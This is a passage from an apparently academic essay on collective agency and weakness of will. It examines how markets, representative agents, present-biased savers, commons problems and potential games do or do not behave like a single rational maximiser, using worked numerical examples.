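Humanity is the hardest case. The philosopher Toby Ord has compared it to an adolescent whose power is growing faster than its wisdom, and suggested that it could have virtues and vices of its own. Sandberg (2025) defends this way of speaking in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure, highly coordinated across time and space, that changes its environment in an organised way for lasting reasons. A patient civilisation would make long-term plans because it understood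 its situation, and would restrain the short-term impulses of its members or of the whole. This kind of patience is close to what a group of present-biased people needs.

Sandberg considers the objection that history follows general laws regardless of what individuals intend, as a gas has a definite pressure no matter how its molecules collide. If so, a civilisation would have no choices to make well or badly. He answers that new ideas are unpredictable and sometimes change the whole system, as when the delegates at Bretton Woods in 1944 designed lasting financial institutions. He also considers the opposite objection, that history is too chaotic for a civilisation to have a character, and rejects it on the grounds that institutions make behaviour more regular.

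These replies show at most that humanity's behaviour is neither wholly fixed nor wholly random, which is also true of a crowd. The stronger objection is that humanity is an agent only as a figure of speech, because it lacks the structure of one. When someone says that humanity lacks the will to stop climate change, there is usually no procedure by which humanity judged that it should, and no earlier decision that binds it. On Pettit's account, humanity then cannot be weak-willed, however badly things turn out.

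Sandberg concedes much of this. He calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy questionable, because independent states control most of what happens and no institution has enough control over them. He thinks this capacity may be growing, and cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone damage and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But each treaty is an agreement among states on one subject, with its own procedures. The treaties are better evidence that states can form a group agent for a particular purpose than that humanity has a single will. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could be weak-willed about a chemical they had resolved to ban even if humanity as a whole had no view about it.

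## Markets and the averaging of individual errors

Unlike a council or a court, a market has no procedure for deciding anything as a group. Its members buy, sell and save for themselves, and the group's behaviour is the total of what they do. Many economists accept that the people around them are irrational but still model markets as rational, because they expect individual mistakes to offset one another or competition to correct them. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, remark that economists often don't state their reasons for this belief.

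### A thousand savers

Suppose 1,000 people would each do best to save 15% of their income. Each misses this figure by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the errors are independent. The standard deviation of the average error is 10/√1,000, or about 0.3 points, so the group's average saving rate is almost certainly between 14% and 16%. But if temptation also makes everyone save 5 points too little, the average falls to about 10%, and it would stay there even if a million more people like them joined the group.

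Errors can also be partly shared. If a tenth of the variance in each person's error comes from something that affects everyone, such as a season of sales, the standard deviation of the average error is about 3.2 points, and it would be almost the same for a million savers.

Whether individual errors cancel out depends on how much of the error people share. Present bias is largely shared, because it pushes most people towards spending now. Fehr and Tyran make the same point about irrationality in general, noting that random mistakes occur but many of the errors psychologists have documented follow a pattern. Practice does not reliably remove these errors, since some errors in judging probabilities persist through repeated trading.

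An accurate average may also hide a lot of hardship. If the independent errors follow a bell curve, about 160 of the 1,000 save less than 5% of their income and another 160 save more than 25%. The first 160 may be poor in old age even though the group saves the right amount on average.

### Random choosers on a budget

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker gave a different reason to expect order from irrational people, which is that they cannot spend more than they have. Suppose each member of a large crowd has 100 units of money to spend on coffee and tea, which cost 1 unit each. They have no preferences, and each picks at random among the baskets that use up all the money. On average they buy 50 of each. If the price of coffee rises to 2, nobody can buy more than 50 coffees, so the average falls to 25. Even if everyone receives another 50 units, enough to buy the old average basket, they buy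 only 37.5 coffees on average.

On average, the crowd always spends half its money on each good, as would one person who maximised the square root of the product of their coffee and tea. The crowd's average therefore passes the test of fit, although no member has any preferences. This somewhat weakens the evidence from the single people whose spending passed Browning and Chiappori's symmetry test, because economists estimate such demand from many people at once.

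A budget makes the crowd respond to prices, but it does not remove a craving that everyone shares. If everyone picks at random from the half of the budget line with more coffee, the crowd spends three quarters of its money on coffee. It still buys less coffee when the price rises, so its behaviour is coherent. An observer would infer that the crowd has a strong taste for coffee.

Markets for goods can show similar order. Fehr and Tyran describe laboratory auctions in which computerised "zero-intelligence" traders made random bids and offers, restricted only by a rule against trading at a loss. Under some conditions these markets reached the allocation economic theory predicts for rational traders. But in other auctions of the same competitive type, prices were systematically wrong.

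### When a few irrational traders move the market

The savers and coffee buyers ignored one another, but in many markets people respond to what they expect others to do. A few irrational members can then have a large effect or almost none. Fehr and Tyran explain the difference by whether actions are strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Actions are complements if one person doing more of something gives others a reason to do more of it too, and substitutes if it gives them a reason to do less.

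Suppose some firms keep their prices too high by mistake. If prices are complements, a rational firm will also charge a high price, which adds to the effect of the mistake. If prices are substitutes, a rational firm will charge a low price, which offsets it.

In one experiment, groups of four people each set a price, and each person's earnings depended on their own price and the average of the other three. Prices were complements, meaning that the higher the others' average price, the higher a person's own best price. Halfway through, the experimenters announced that they were cutting the money supply by two thirds, which lowered the equilibrium average price from 18 to 6 but left real earnings in equilibrium unchanged. Groups that saw their possible earnings in real terms adjusted quickly, but groups that saw them in nominal terms took a long time, and their income fell by roughly half while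 prices were out of equilibrium.

Most of these people were not confused by the nominal figures. When each played against three computers that they knew would respond rationally, prices fell quickly even with nominal figures. They had kept their prices high against other people because they expected those people to be confused, or to expect others to be confused.

Fehr and Tyran also calculated what should happen if three players expect last period's average price to continue and the fourth is fully rational. The group needs 11 periods to reach the new equilibrium with complements, but only two with substitutes. If all four players expected last period's price to continue, the group would need 12 periods in either case, so the rational player greatly speeds up adjustment only with substitutes. In the experiment with substitutes, about 70% of the players moved to the new equilibrium at once.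 Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, attribute the difference between the two cases to expectations, which were flexible with substitutes and slow to change with complements. Players also lose more from mistakes with substitutes, because the best response is further from what the irrational players do, and this may have made people think harder.

The same distinction applies to weak-willed savers. If many people fail to save, capital becomes scarce and its return rises, which gives others a reason to save more. But if people spend to keep up with their neighbours, one person's lapse gives others a reason to spend. Both effects probably occur in any society, and their relative strength determines how far a few patient people can offset the others' undersaving.

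### When a market has a representative agent

Even if every member of a society is perfectly rational, their combined choices may not look like those of one person, because the total can depend on how income is distributed. Suppose Ana spends 10 cents of any extra dollar on coffee and Dan spends 50 cents. If $100 moves from Ana to Dan, the pair spends $40 more on coffee, even though prices and their total income haven't changed. A single person with the pair's total income would have no reason to buy more.

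In 1953 the economist Terence Gorman gave a condition that removes this problem. At any given prices, all the members must divide an extra dollar among goods in the same way. If p stands for the prices and mᵢ for a member's income, that member's demand for each good must have the form

aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ.

The first term can differ between members, but b must be the same for all of them. Total demand then depends only on prices and total income, so moving money between members does not affect it. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, mentions another sufficient condition: each member's spending on every good rises in proportion to income, and each receives a fixed share of total income whatever the prices. He thinks few economists would find such conditions plausible.

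In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv require a representative to have the same kind of preferences as the group's members, as well as matching the group's choices. They find that such a representative exists only if the members' utility functions meet very restrictive conditions. The functions must be linear in what people receive, and any number that distinguishes one member from another, such as a degree of risk aversion, must appear in a separate term that is added on. Constantine and Patience don't meet the second condition, because a discount factor multiplies future benefits.

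Without such conditions, almost nothing about individual rationality carries over to the total. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu established this in the 1970s in a series of results about excess demand, which is what people want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. As Kirman explains, three properties carry over from rational individuals to the total:

- Excess demand changes continuously as prices change.
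- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price has no effect.

Debreu proved that no other property carries over. For any pattern of total excess demand with these three properties, some population of textbook maximisers would produce it, at least when no price is too close to zero. Some of these patterns have several equilibria or unstable ones.

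A small example shows how coherence can disappear. Ana and Dan each have 30 units of money. Ana wants coffee first and buys tea only if she has money left over. Dan has the opposite priorities.

| | Coffee costs 2, tea costs 1 | Coffee costs 1, tea costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 coffee, no tea | 16 coffee, 7 tea |
| Dan | 7 coffee, 16 tea | 15 tea, no coffee |
| Total | 22 coffee, 16 tea | 16 coffee, 22 tea |

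Each person's choices are consistent. Ana could have bought her first basket at the second set of prices but chose something else, and she could not afford her second basket at the first set of prices. The pair spends 60 each time, but at each set of prices, the total it bought at the other set would have cost only 54. A single maximiser who strictly preferred one total to the other would not make both choices.

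The pair fails the test of fit, but a trader cannot pump it as the architect pumped the town council. Ana and Dan must each consent to any trade they take part in, which protects them as vetoes protect a government with two chambers. (This need for consent is why some theorists say a market has incomplete preferences.)

Making the members more alike does not solve the problem. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that a population with identical preferences and almost equal incomes can still produce any of Debreu's patterns. Variety sometimes helps. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if tastes are spread widely enough, total demand is well behaved and the economy has a single stable equilibrium. His result assumes only that people keep within their budgets, so it has much in common with Becker's. At the limit of this spread, the economy behaves like one textbook consumer, but Kirman denies that this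 consumer meaningfully represents the members.

Testing a representative agent against data is also difficult because the test assumes that one agent can stand for the group. Consumption in the United States changes more smoothly than a model with one long-lived planner predicts. Economists responded by giving the planner more complicated expectations. Kirman prefers an explanation by Richard Clarida, who obtained the same smoothness by adding up the consumption of ordinary savers of different ages.

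### A representative who disagrees with everyone

A utility function that reproduces a group's total purchases exactly may still be unreliable for judging policies. Kirman warns that the representative consumer it describes may prefer one situation to another when every member of the group prefers the second. Michael Jerison constructed the first numerical example in 1984, with two people who always receive fixed shares of total income. The representative's purchases equal their combined purchases at all prices, but it ranks two particular situations in the opposite order from both of them.

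This is possible because the representative's utility function depends only on total purchases, and the same total can be divided in ways that suit the members well or badly. The group also never reveals the disagreement by choosing directly between the two situations. If each member prefers their basket in the second situation, they must have been unable to afford it in the first, so the group could not have afforded the total either. The economist therefore has to infer the representative's preference from what the group buys at other prices.

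Such a representative can be an expected-utility maximiser, but it breaks the Pareto condition, unlike the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem. It may also stop representing the group when a policy changes who has the money. Kirman cites a study of limits on borrowing to buy shares. The limits restrict only some investors, so the representative that matches the market before they are introduced does not match it afterwards.

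### Present-biased savers who look consistent

In one important case, a whole economy of present-biased people behaves like a consistent maximiser. In *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (1999), Barro asked whether economists could keep their standard growth model if people discount the future as Laibson describes. Households in that model divide output between consumption and capital, which helps to produce later output. Barro found that with logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the economy follows exactly the path that ordinary discounters with a higher rate of impatience would choose.

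The result is easiest to see in the beta-delta model, where beta discounts everything that is not immediate. A person with logarithmic utility divides their wealth, meaning savings plus the present value of future wages, between dates in proportion to each date's weight. The interest rate does not affect this division, because a higher rate encourages people to buy more future consumption by making it cheaper, but also reduces the money they need to buy the same amount, and the two effects cancel.

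For the present-biased saver, the weights are 1 for today and βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on for later years. They add up to 1 + βδ/(1 − δ). The saver therefore spends this share of wealth today:

(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ).

An ordinary discounter with a factor of γ has weights that add up to 1/(1 − γ), and so spends a share of 1 − γ. The two shares are equal if

γ = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ).

With a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 0.96 per year, the equivalent discount factor γ is 0.672/0.712, or about 0.944. The present-biased saver spends 5.6% of wealth each year, exactly as an ordinary discounter with a factor of 0.944 does. Without present bias, the saver would spend 4%. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021) derive the same formula in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*. Present bias divides the long-run rate of impatience by beta, so 4.2% a year becomes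 6.0%. Barro's continuous-time version gives approximately the same rule.

Although this behaviour looks consistent, the saver may break a plan every year. Suppose someone with wealth of 1,000 earns 5% interest and wrongly expects to be patient from next year on. They spend 56 this year, which leaves 991 after interest, and plan to spend 4% of that, about 40, next year. When next year comes, they spend 5.6% again, about 56. An observer who sees only the spending sees a steady 5.6% of wealth and cannot tell that the saver keeps abandoning plans.

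Borissov and colleagues treat Barro's household as naive, meaning that it does not foresee its own lapses. Barro describes an equilibrium in which the household takes account of its later choices. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had shown in 1968 that naive savers and savers who foresee their lapses behave identically when utility is logarithmic and the return on capital is constant.

If all savers have the same beta and delta, the economy also meets Gorman's condition for saving. Everyone spends 5.6% of an extra dollar of wealth, so one representative with a discount factor of 0.944 matches their total spending however unequally wealth is distributed. But if half have a beta of 0.5 and half a beta of 0.9, the first group spends 7.7% of its wealth and the second 4.4%. Total spending then depends on how much wealth each group owns, so the representative's discount factor changes as wealth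 moves between them.

Borissov and colleagues studied naive savers who correctly foresee interest rates and wages, and whose utility belongs to the family that economists usually use in growth models. They proved that such a saver matches an ordinary discounter only if utility is logarithmic or the interest rate never changes. In Barro's example of a mismatch, people dislike uneven consumption more than logarithmic utility implies, and the economy starts with little capital. Interest rates fall as the economy grows, and savers seem to become more patient, so no constant discount factor fits their behaviour.

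The equivalence also fails once people can commit to their future spending. A present-biased household may value this ability highly, but an ordinary discounter gains nothing from it because they already expect to follow their plan. Barro calculated what would happen if households suddenly gained the ability to commit permanently. The first column below shows how much the household's annual rate of impatience for the immediate future exceeds its long-run rate of 2%.

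| Extra impatience at first | Immediate rise in consumption | Long-run rise in capital | Value of commitment, as a share of starting capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 76% | 96% | 26% |
| 20 points | 29% | 23% | 1.4% |
| 10 points | 14% | 10% | About 0 |

The last column shows how much extra capital a household without commitment would need at the start to be as well off as one with it. The most impatient households would need 26% more. Their behaviour without commitment is coherent, and would look to an observer like that of contented but impatient people, but it is far from what they would choose if they could commit. Even a short commitment would be useful, since Barro finds that binding themselves one year ahead would be worth 19% to them.

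These figures measure welfare by the household's preferences on the day it gains the power to commit. On that day it spends more and commits itself to saving later, so the figures do not show that commitment benefits its later selves, who have to do the extra saving. Other standards of welfare could give other answers, and knowing that the household's spending fits a utility function does not help us choose between them.

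Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes another way an economy can look rational without rational members, which he calls "pseudo-rationality". In his model, some workers plan well, some accept whatever saving rate their employer sets, and some spend everything they have. The government taxes wages to pay pensions, and employers choose a sensible default rate. On average, consumption then satisfies the same condition at retirement as it would if everybody planned, with no sudden drop. An economist who studied only the averages would conclude that people are lifetime maximisers, even though some retire with no savings they can draw on and many others save at exactly the default rate.

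### Competition and the money pump

People with inconsistent preferences are supposed to be easy to exploit, yet most do not go bankrupt through foolish trades. Laibson illustrates why they might be safe with the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save his life. He would pay any price for one, but in an ordinary market he pays what everyone else pays. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer could charge him everything he has.

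He gives a worked example of a present-biased consumer who has 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. Her utility is logarithmic, with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1, and she wrongly expects to be free of present bias tomorrow. A monopolist offers to exchange her claims on the first day and again on the second. A competitive market also lets her trade twice, exchanging one unit on any day for one unit on any other.

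| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the monopolist's first offer | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the monopolist's second offer | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| After her first competitive trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| After her second competitive trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose a consumer has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume over three days, and trades with a monopolist without foreseeing her later trades. On the first day she wants equal amounts on the second and third days, and gives up some of her total to get them. On the second day she wants twice as much that day as on the third, and gives up some more. She ends with less on every day than she started with. A consumer who foresaw the second trade would keep her original 3, 2 and 1, because the monopolist could find no profitable offer that she would accept.

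Competition protects a present-biased consumer from being exploited through a series of trades. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. This holds whatever she believes about her own future behaviour, provided that her utility adds up over dates. Competing traders bid away the profit from exploiting her, so each trade leaves the market value of her claims unchanged. She therefore cannot end up with a collection of claims that is smaller on every day, because it would have a lower market value. The trader who exploited the present-biased person on day 100 gave 9 at once for a claim to 15 the next day, and a rival could profitably have offered more.

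The theorem assumes that trading is free. An earlier version, *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), found that if trading has costs, sure losses become plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. Someone who pays a broker to make a swap and pays again to reverse it can end up with less, even if neither broker makes an excessive profit.

A competitive market can still leave a present-biased person worse off than no market. Laibson gives a consumer with the same tastes claims to 2.5 units on the first day, 2 on the second and 1.5 on the third. This time she knows that she will be present-biased tomorrow. Trading at one for one, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. On each of the three days, she would rather have her original claims. On the first day, the extra half unit does not make up for the half unit she loses on the third, and on the second and third days only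 the loss still affects her.

She trades on the first day because she cannot stop herself from trading on the second. If she kept to her 2.5 units on the first day, her second-day self would have claims worth 3.5 and would spend about 2.33 of them that day, leaving 1.17 for the third. Her first-day self likes that even less than spending 3, 2 and 1 units over the three days, so she spends more on the first day. By her total claims, she passes the test of sure loss, since she still has 6 units. But if we treat her three selves as members of a group, the group fails the test, because free trade has made every member worse off.

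Markets for tempting goods have a similar defect. Kőszegi (2005), in *On the Feasibility of Market Solutions to Self-Control Problems*, finds that people consume too much of a harmful good, by their own standards, when they buy it at the moment of consumption and cannot commit in advance. Competition keeps the price low but does not reduce the temptation.

Competition may also fail to protect people who overlook part of the price. In a model by Xavier Gabaix and Laibson, banks compete for customers, some of whom forget about extra fees. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, half the customers pay $90 in fees they did not expect, and the other half avoid the fees through effort worth $20 to them. Competition drives the price of the account down to $55. The careless customers pay $145 in all, while the total for the careful ones is $75, including their effort.

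An honest bank that charged $100 with no fees could not attract the careful customers. If it explained the fees to the careless ones, they would be better off staying where they were and avoiding the fees. So no bank gains from educating anyone. Laibson and Yariv's theorem allows people to be wrong about what they will do later, but these customers are wrong about what the account will cost them.

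### Who ends up with the capital

A market might also become more rational over time if sensible people gained wealth at the expense of the others. Frank Ramsey conjectured something like this about patience in 1928. As *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes it, the most patient people eventually own all the capital and everyone else consumes only enough to live.

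Another economist, Robert Becker, proved a version of the conjecture in 1980. The people in his model live for ever, discount at constant but different rates, earn wages and cannot borrow. The economy has one stationary equilibrium, in which the most patient person's discount factor sets the interest rate, that person owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

A person with discount factor δ wants to keep their consumption steady only if δ(1 + r) = 1, where r is the interest rate. That rate is about 4.2% for a discount factor of 0.96 and about 6.4% for 0.94. If the rate were 6.4%, the more patient person would keep accumulating capital, which would push its return down. At 4.2%, the more patient person is content to hold what they have, but the less patient person prefers to consume more now and runs down their savings until none are left.

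The ban on borrowing protects the impatient. Truman Bewley analysed an economy without the ban in 1982 and found that impatient people borrow against all their future wages, so their consumption eventually falls towards zero. This happens however small the difference in patience, but a small difference takes a long time to matter. If utility is logarithmic and people can borrow freely, the ratio of the patient person's consumption to the impatient person's grows by a factor of 0.96/0.94 each year, so it doubles in about 33 years. Few people's patience stays constant for several such periods, and their heirs may not share it.

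If selection of this kind worked, it would make the capital market behave like one patient maximiser even though most of society was impatient. The impatient would still work, buy goods and vote, and in Becker's economy their wages would still pay for much of what the society consumed. Fehr and Tyran doubt that markets drive out irrational people in general. No mechanism would remove a shopper with cyclic preferences from the market for shoes. Even in finance, irrational traders may take larger risks and earn higher average returns, which could keep them in business.

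Becker's and Bewley's results cover people who discount at constant rates, so they do not directly show what happens to present-biased savers. But under Barro's equivalence, which requires logarithmic utility and free borrowing, each present-biased saver behaves like an ordinary discounter with the factor γ. Wealth therefore moves towards whoever has the highest γ and so spends the smallest share of their wealth, whether or not they are consistent. Someone with a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 0.96 has a γ of 0.944 and loses ground to a consistent person with a factor of 0.95. With the same beta and a delta of 0.98, they would have a γ of about 0.972 and would eventually own almost everything, even if they broke their plans every year.

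If utility is not logarithmic, the winner may depend on the interest rate. Suppose people dislike uneven consumption twice as strongly as logarithmic utility implies. By Borissov and colleagues' formula for constant interest rates, the saver with a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 0.96 then behaves like an ordinary discounter with a factor of 0.945 at an interest rate of 4%, and 0.939 at 8%. A consistent person with a factor of 0.942 would be less patient than this saver at 4% but more patient at 8%. The interest rate changes as the savers' wealth changes, so there may be no fixed order of patience by which the market could select them.

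## Collective action and commitment

A shopper in a competitive market pays for what she takes, but nobody charges the people who share a river or a fishing ground, and each of them bears only part of the harm their own use causes. Such a group can agree completely about what would be best and still not do it, even if every member is patient and strong-willed.

### Three farms and one aquifer

Suppose three farms pump water from the same aquifer. Each unit of water is worth 12 to the farm that uses it, but the more the farms pump, the deeper the water lies and the more it costs to raise. A farm that pumps x units when all three together pump X earns

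x(12 − X).

Together they earn X(12 − X), which peaks at 36 when X is 6. If each farm pumps 2 units, each earns 12, the most any of them can earn when all pump the same amount.

But a farm whose neighbours pump 4 units between them earns x(8 − x) from pumping x units, so it does best by pumping 4. Its earnings rise from 12 to 16, while each neighbour's fall from 12 to 8. The neighbours have similar reasons to pump more, and the farms stop changing their use only when each pumps 3. Each farm's neighbours then pump 6 between them, so it earns x(6 − x) and does best by staying at 3. Total use is 9 units, and each farm earns 9, for a total of 27.

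Economists call this free-riding: benefiting from other people's restraint or effort without contributing one's own. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". It gets worse as the group grows. Eleven farms with the same formula would pump 11 units and earn 11 between them, when they could have earned 36. Yet on Pettit's account the farms would not be weak-willed as a group, because they have no procedure for making joint judgements.

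### What the farms maximise

The farms' behaviour is nevertheless coherent. In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a class of situations that they called potential games. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions captures every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes their action and the others do not, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If the farms pump a, b and c units, the function is

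P = 12(a + b + c) − (a² + b² + c²) − (ab + ac + bc).

Suppose the farms start from the best outcome and take turns to choose whatever suits them.

| Pumping by A, B and C | Earnings of A, B and C | Total earnings | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 48 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 16, 8, 8 | 32 | 52 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 12, 9, 6 | 27 | 53 |
| 4, 3, 2.5 | 10, 7.5, 6.25 | 23.75 | 53.25 |
| 3, 3, 3, where they settle | 9, 9, 9 | 27 | 54 |

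Farm A gains 4 from its first move, then farm B gains 1 and farm C gains 0.25. Each selfish move raises P by the amount that the farm gains, and the farms stop when P reaches its maximum, 54. P is only 48 in the outcome that all three prefer.

The formula for the farms' total earnings is almost the same as P, but it subtracts the products ab, ac and bc twice instead of once, because the two farms in each pair raise each other's costs. The farms therefore behave like a planner who adds up their earnings but counts only half the harm they do to one another. P does not measure anyone's welfare, and no farm wants the group to maximise it.

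The group still passes the test of fit, since one stable function over amounts of water explains its behaviour. P also predicts new choices. If a court limits farm A to 1 unit, the other two will pump about 3.67 each, the amounts that maximise P under that limit.

However, the group fails the test of sure loss by its members' standards. Suppose each farm has a pump that can raise only 2 units, and a contractor offers to enlarge it to 3 for a fee of 0.9. The larger pump raises a farm's earnings by 3 if neither neighbour has one, by 2 if one does and by 1 if both do. The gain always exceeds the fee, so every farm buys the larger pump and ends up with 8.1 instead of 12. P still rises from 48 to 51.3 after the fees, so the group has done well by that measure. A group can therefore be a coherent maximiser and still pay for a change that leaves every member poorer.

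A function such as P exists only in special cases. With smooth payoffs like these, it exists only if, for every pair of farms, each one's pumping has the same effect on what the other gains from pumping an extra unit. This resembles the symmetry that Browning and Chiappori tested in couples' spending. Drivers choosing routes through a congested city also form a potential game. But no such function exists if a man wants to dress differently from his neighbour and the neighbour wants to dress like him. If both start in brown coats, the man changes to blue, the neighbour copies him, the man changes back to brown, and the neighbour copies him again. Each change benefits whoever makes it, yet the two end up where they began, so no function could have risen at every step.

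### What present bias adds

The farmers have so far counted all their costs in full. Suppose instead that they sell their crops now and pay for pumping later, and that each has a beta of 0.7, so each counts only 70% of the later cost when deciding how much to pump. The comparison case is a single farmer who owns the whole aquifer. Earnings below count all costs in full.

| | Total use, no present bias | Total earnings | Total use, beta of 0.7 | Total earnings |
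|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 6 | 36 | 8.6 | 29.4 |
| Three farms | 9 | 27 | 12.9 | −11.0 |

A sole owner loses 6.6 through present bias, and three farms without present bias lose 9 through free-riding. Three farms with both problems lose 47, and would have been better off leaving the water in the ground. Weakness of will has not made the group any less coherent, because the farms' choices still maximise a single function, which is P with all its costs multiplied by 0.7.

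The same two problems arise when people must contribute to a shared benefit. Suppose a contribution costs one person 1 now and later yields 0.05 to each of 100 people, including the contributor. The total benefit is 5, but someone with a beta of 0.7 values their own share at only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so they keep their money. Present bias makes almost no difference here, because someone without it would also refuse to pay 1 for a benefit of 0.05.

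Under a rule that makes everyone contribute, each person pays 1 and later receives 5, which they now value at 3.5, so they vote for the rule even if it starts at once. If they vote on a rule that starts next year, beta applies to both the cost and the benefit and cancels out. This doesn't change the result when the benefit is 5, but it matters if the project is less valuable. The table shows how a self-interested member values each proposal when deciding, with delta set to 1.

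| Benefit to each person from one contribution | Contributing alone now | Rule for everyone, starting now | Rule for everyone, starting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.965 | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| 0.0125 | −0.991 | −0.125 | +0.175 |

Everyone would still get back 25% more than they contributed to the less valuable project. Its supporters must make contributions binding on everyone, to prevent free-riding, and delay the start, so that present bias doesn't affect the vote. A delay alone would achieve nothing, because a selfish member would be no more willing to contribute next year than today.

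Present bias makes more difference to what people do when they care about their neighbours. Someone who values everybody's benefits equally would weigh the cost of 1 against 3.5 for the better project and contribute without being made to. For the other project, they would weigh 1 against 0.875 and refuse to contribute, though a month earlier they would have condemned refusing.

### When one contribution seems to make no difference

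Even people who care about the result often say that their own contribution would change nothing. The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls this the inefficacy problem. Soon (2021), in *An intrapersonal, intertemporal solution to an interpersonal dilemma*, explains how it arises when a harm occurs only past some threshold. One more person's cooperation can't prevent the harm if too few others cooperate, and isn't needed if enough already do. Voting for a government that would fix the problem raises the same difficulty, since a single vote rarely changes who governs.

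Several philosophers, including Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan, have answered by appealing to expected utility. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 100 and orders one crate fewer for every 100 customers who stop buying. A customer who stops has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 100 chickens, so on average they save one. Nefsky and Mark Budolfson reply that a single act need not have the average effect of all such acts, and Soon agrees with them. Budolfson thinks real supply chains make the expected effect of one shopper's choice far smaller than the average.

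Other cases have no threshold. In an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a person wears a medical device with a dial. Each turn earns her $10,000 and increases her pain by too little to notice. Each turn seems worth taking, but she ends up in agony that the money can't make up for. She resembles the coffee drinker who could not taste a single lump of sugar, except that nobody is exploiting her. A crowd can go wrong in the same way. The philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier described a thousand torturers who each turn a switch once, adding imperceptibly to a victim's pain.

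Soon uses this resemblance to argue that people have reasons to cooperate. A person writing a book has no decisive reason to write on any particular day, since one day makes no difference, but she finishes it by committing to it and treating the commitment as binding. Someone committed to limiting climate change would have the same sort of reason to drive less. Soon limits this argument to people who already have such commitments. Even for them the parallel is imperfect, because a writer who keeps her commitment every day finishes the book, whereas a driver who keeps hers for fifty years may see no change in the climate.

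### One person as a crowd of selves

Other writers have used the resemblance in reverse, to explain weakness of will as a collective action problem within one person. The forum post *Akrasia as a collective action problem* gives the example of Maud, who sets her alarm for six but keeps pressing snooze. If she gets up, her morning self bears the whole burden, while her later selves that day share the benefits. If she stays in bed, her morning self enjoys the extra sleep and leaves the later ones worse off, much as a farm that pumps too much gains at the other farms' expense.

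The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, describes the will as a bargaining situation, like the "will" of a nation. A person sees a series of similar choices as something like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Ainslie assumes hyperbolic discounting, but the beta-delta model produces the same structure.

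The person with a beta of 0.6 and a delta of 0.95 per day can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, and will face the same choice again in a week. These are the values of the two choices combined, as the person sees them today.

| | Waits next week | Gives in next week |
|---|---|---|
| Waits today | 14.52 | 12.74 |
| Gives in today | 15.97 | 14.19 |

Giving in today is better in either column, so the person gives in, and next week the same reasoning applies. But waiting both times is worth 14.52, while giving in both times is worth only 14.19. If the person believes that today's choice shows what they will do next week, only those two outcomes matter, and they wait. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie argues that seeing the present choice as a test case in this way provides the extra motivation that people experience as willpower. The most attractive outcome, worth 15.97, is to give in "just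 this once" and wait next time, which corresponds to pumping 4 units while one's neighbours keep to 2.

Ainslie's account also explains why self-control can be brittle. A person who treats each choice as a test may see one lapse as proof that all later efforts will fail, and so give up altogether. Someone afraid of giving up in this way may follow a rule long after it has stopped being useful. Ainslie accepts that this way of staying consistent has compulsive side-effects.

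The forum post uses the comparison to suggest three remedies for Maud. She can "legislate" by ordering herself out of bed, "negotiate" by promising herself a good breakfast or an occasional lie-in, or "deputize" by asking a friend to hold her to her plan. But its author cannot find a counterpart to a Pigovian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. A government can tax a polluting factory and spend the money on the factory's neighbours, but if Maud deprives herself of sleep the next day as a punishment, she also punishes selves who did nothing wrong. One commenter replies that the selves who most love sleep would suffer most. Another doubts that Maud contains any agents that can bargain.

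A deeper difference is that farms can retaliate against each other, but later selves cannot retaliate against earlier ones because they act in a fixed order. If one farm breaks an agreement, the others can pump more and leave it worse off. Maud's evening self can do nothing to that morning's self, who has already had the extra sleep. Only her concern for later selves and her belief that they will follow her example restrain the morning self. Everyone on the three farms can also meet to vote or sign an agreement, which selves at different times cannot do.

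These differences make cooperation harder for Maud in some ways, but she also has an advantage. Her morning self cares about the rest of her day, though less than she should, and doesn't have to rely on strangers to do their share. The farms' owners may not care about one another at all. Even if they agree to limit their pumping, each will later face the choice that Maud faces every morning.

### Voters who undo their own savings

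A group that can adopt rules for everybody might be better at keeping its plans than its members are at keeping theirs. Economic models suggest that this depends on which decisions its members make together.

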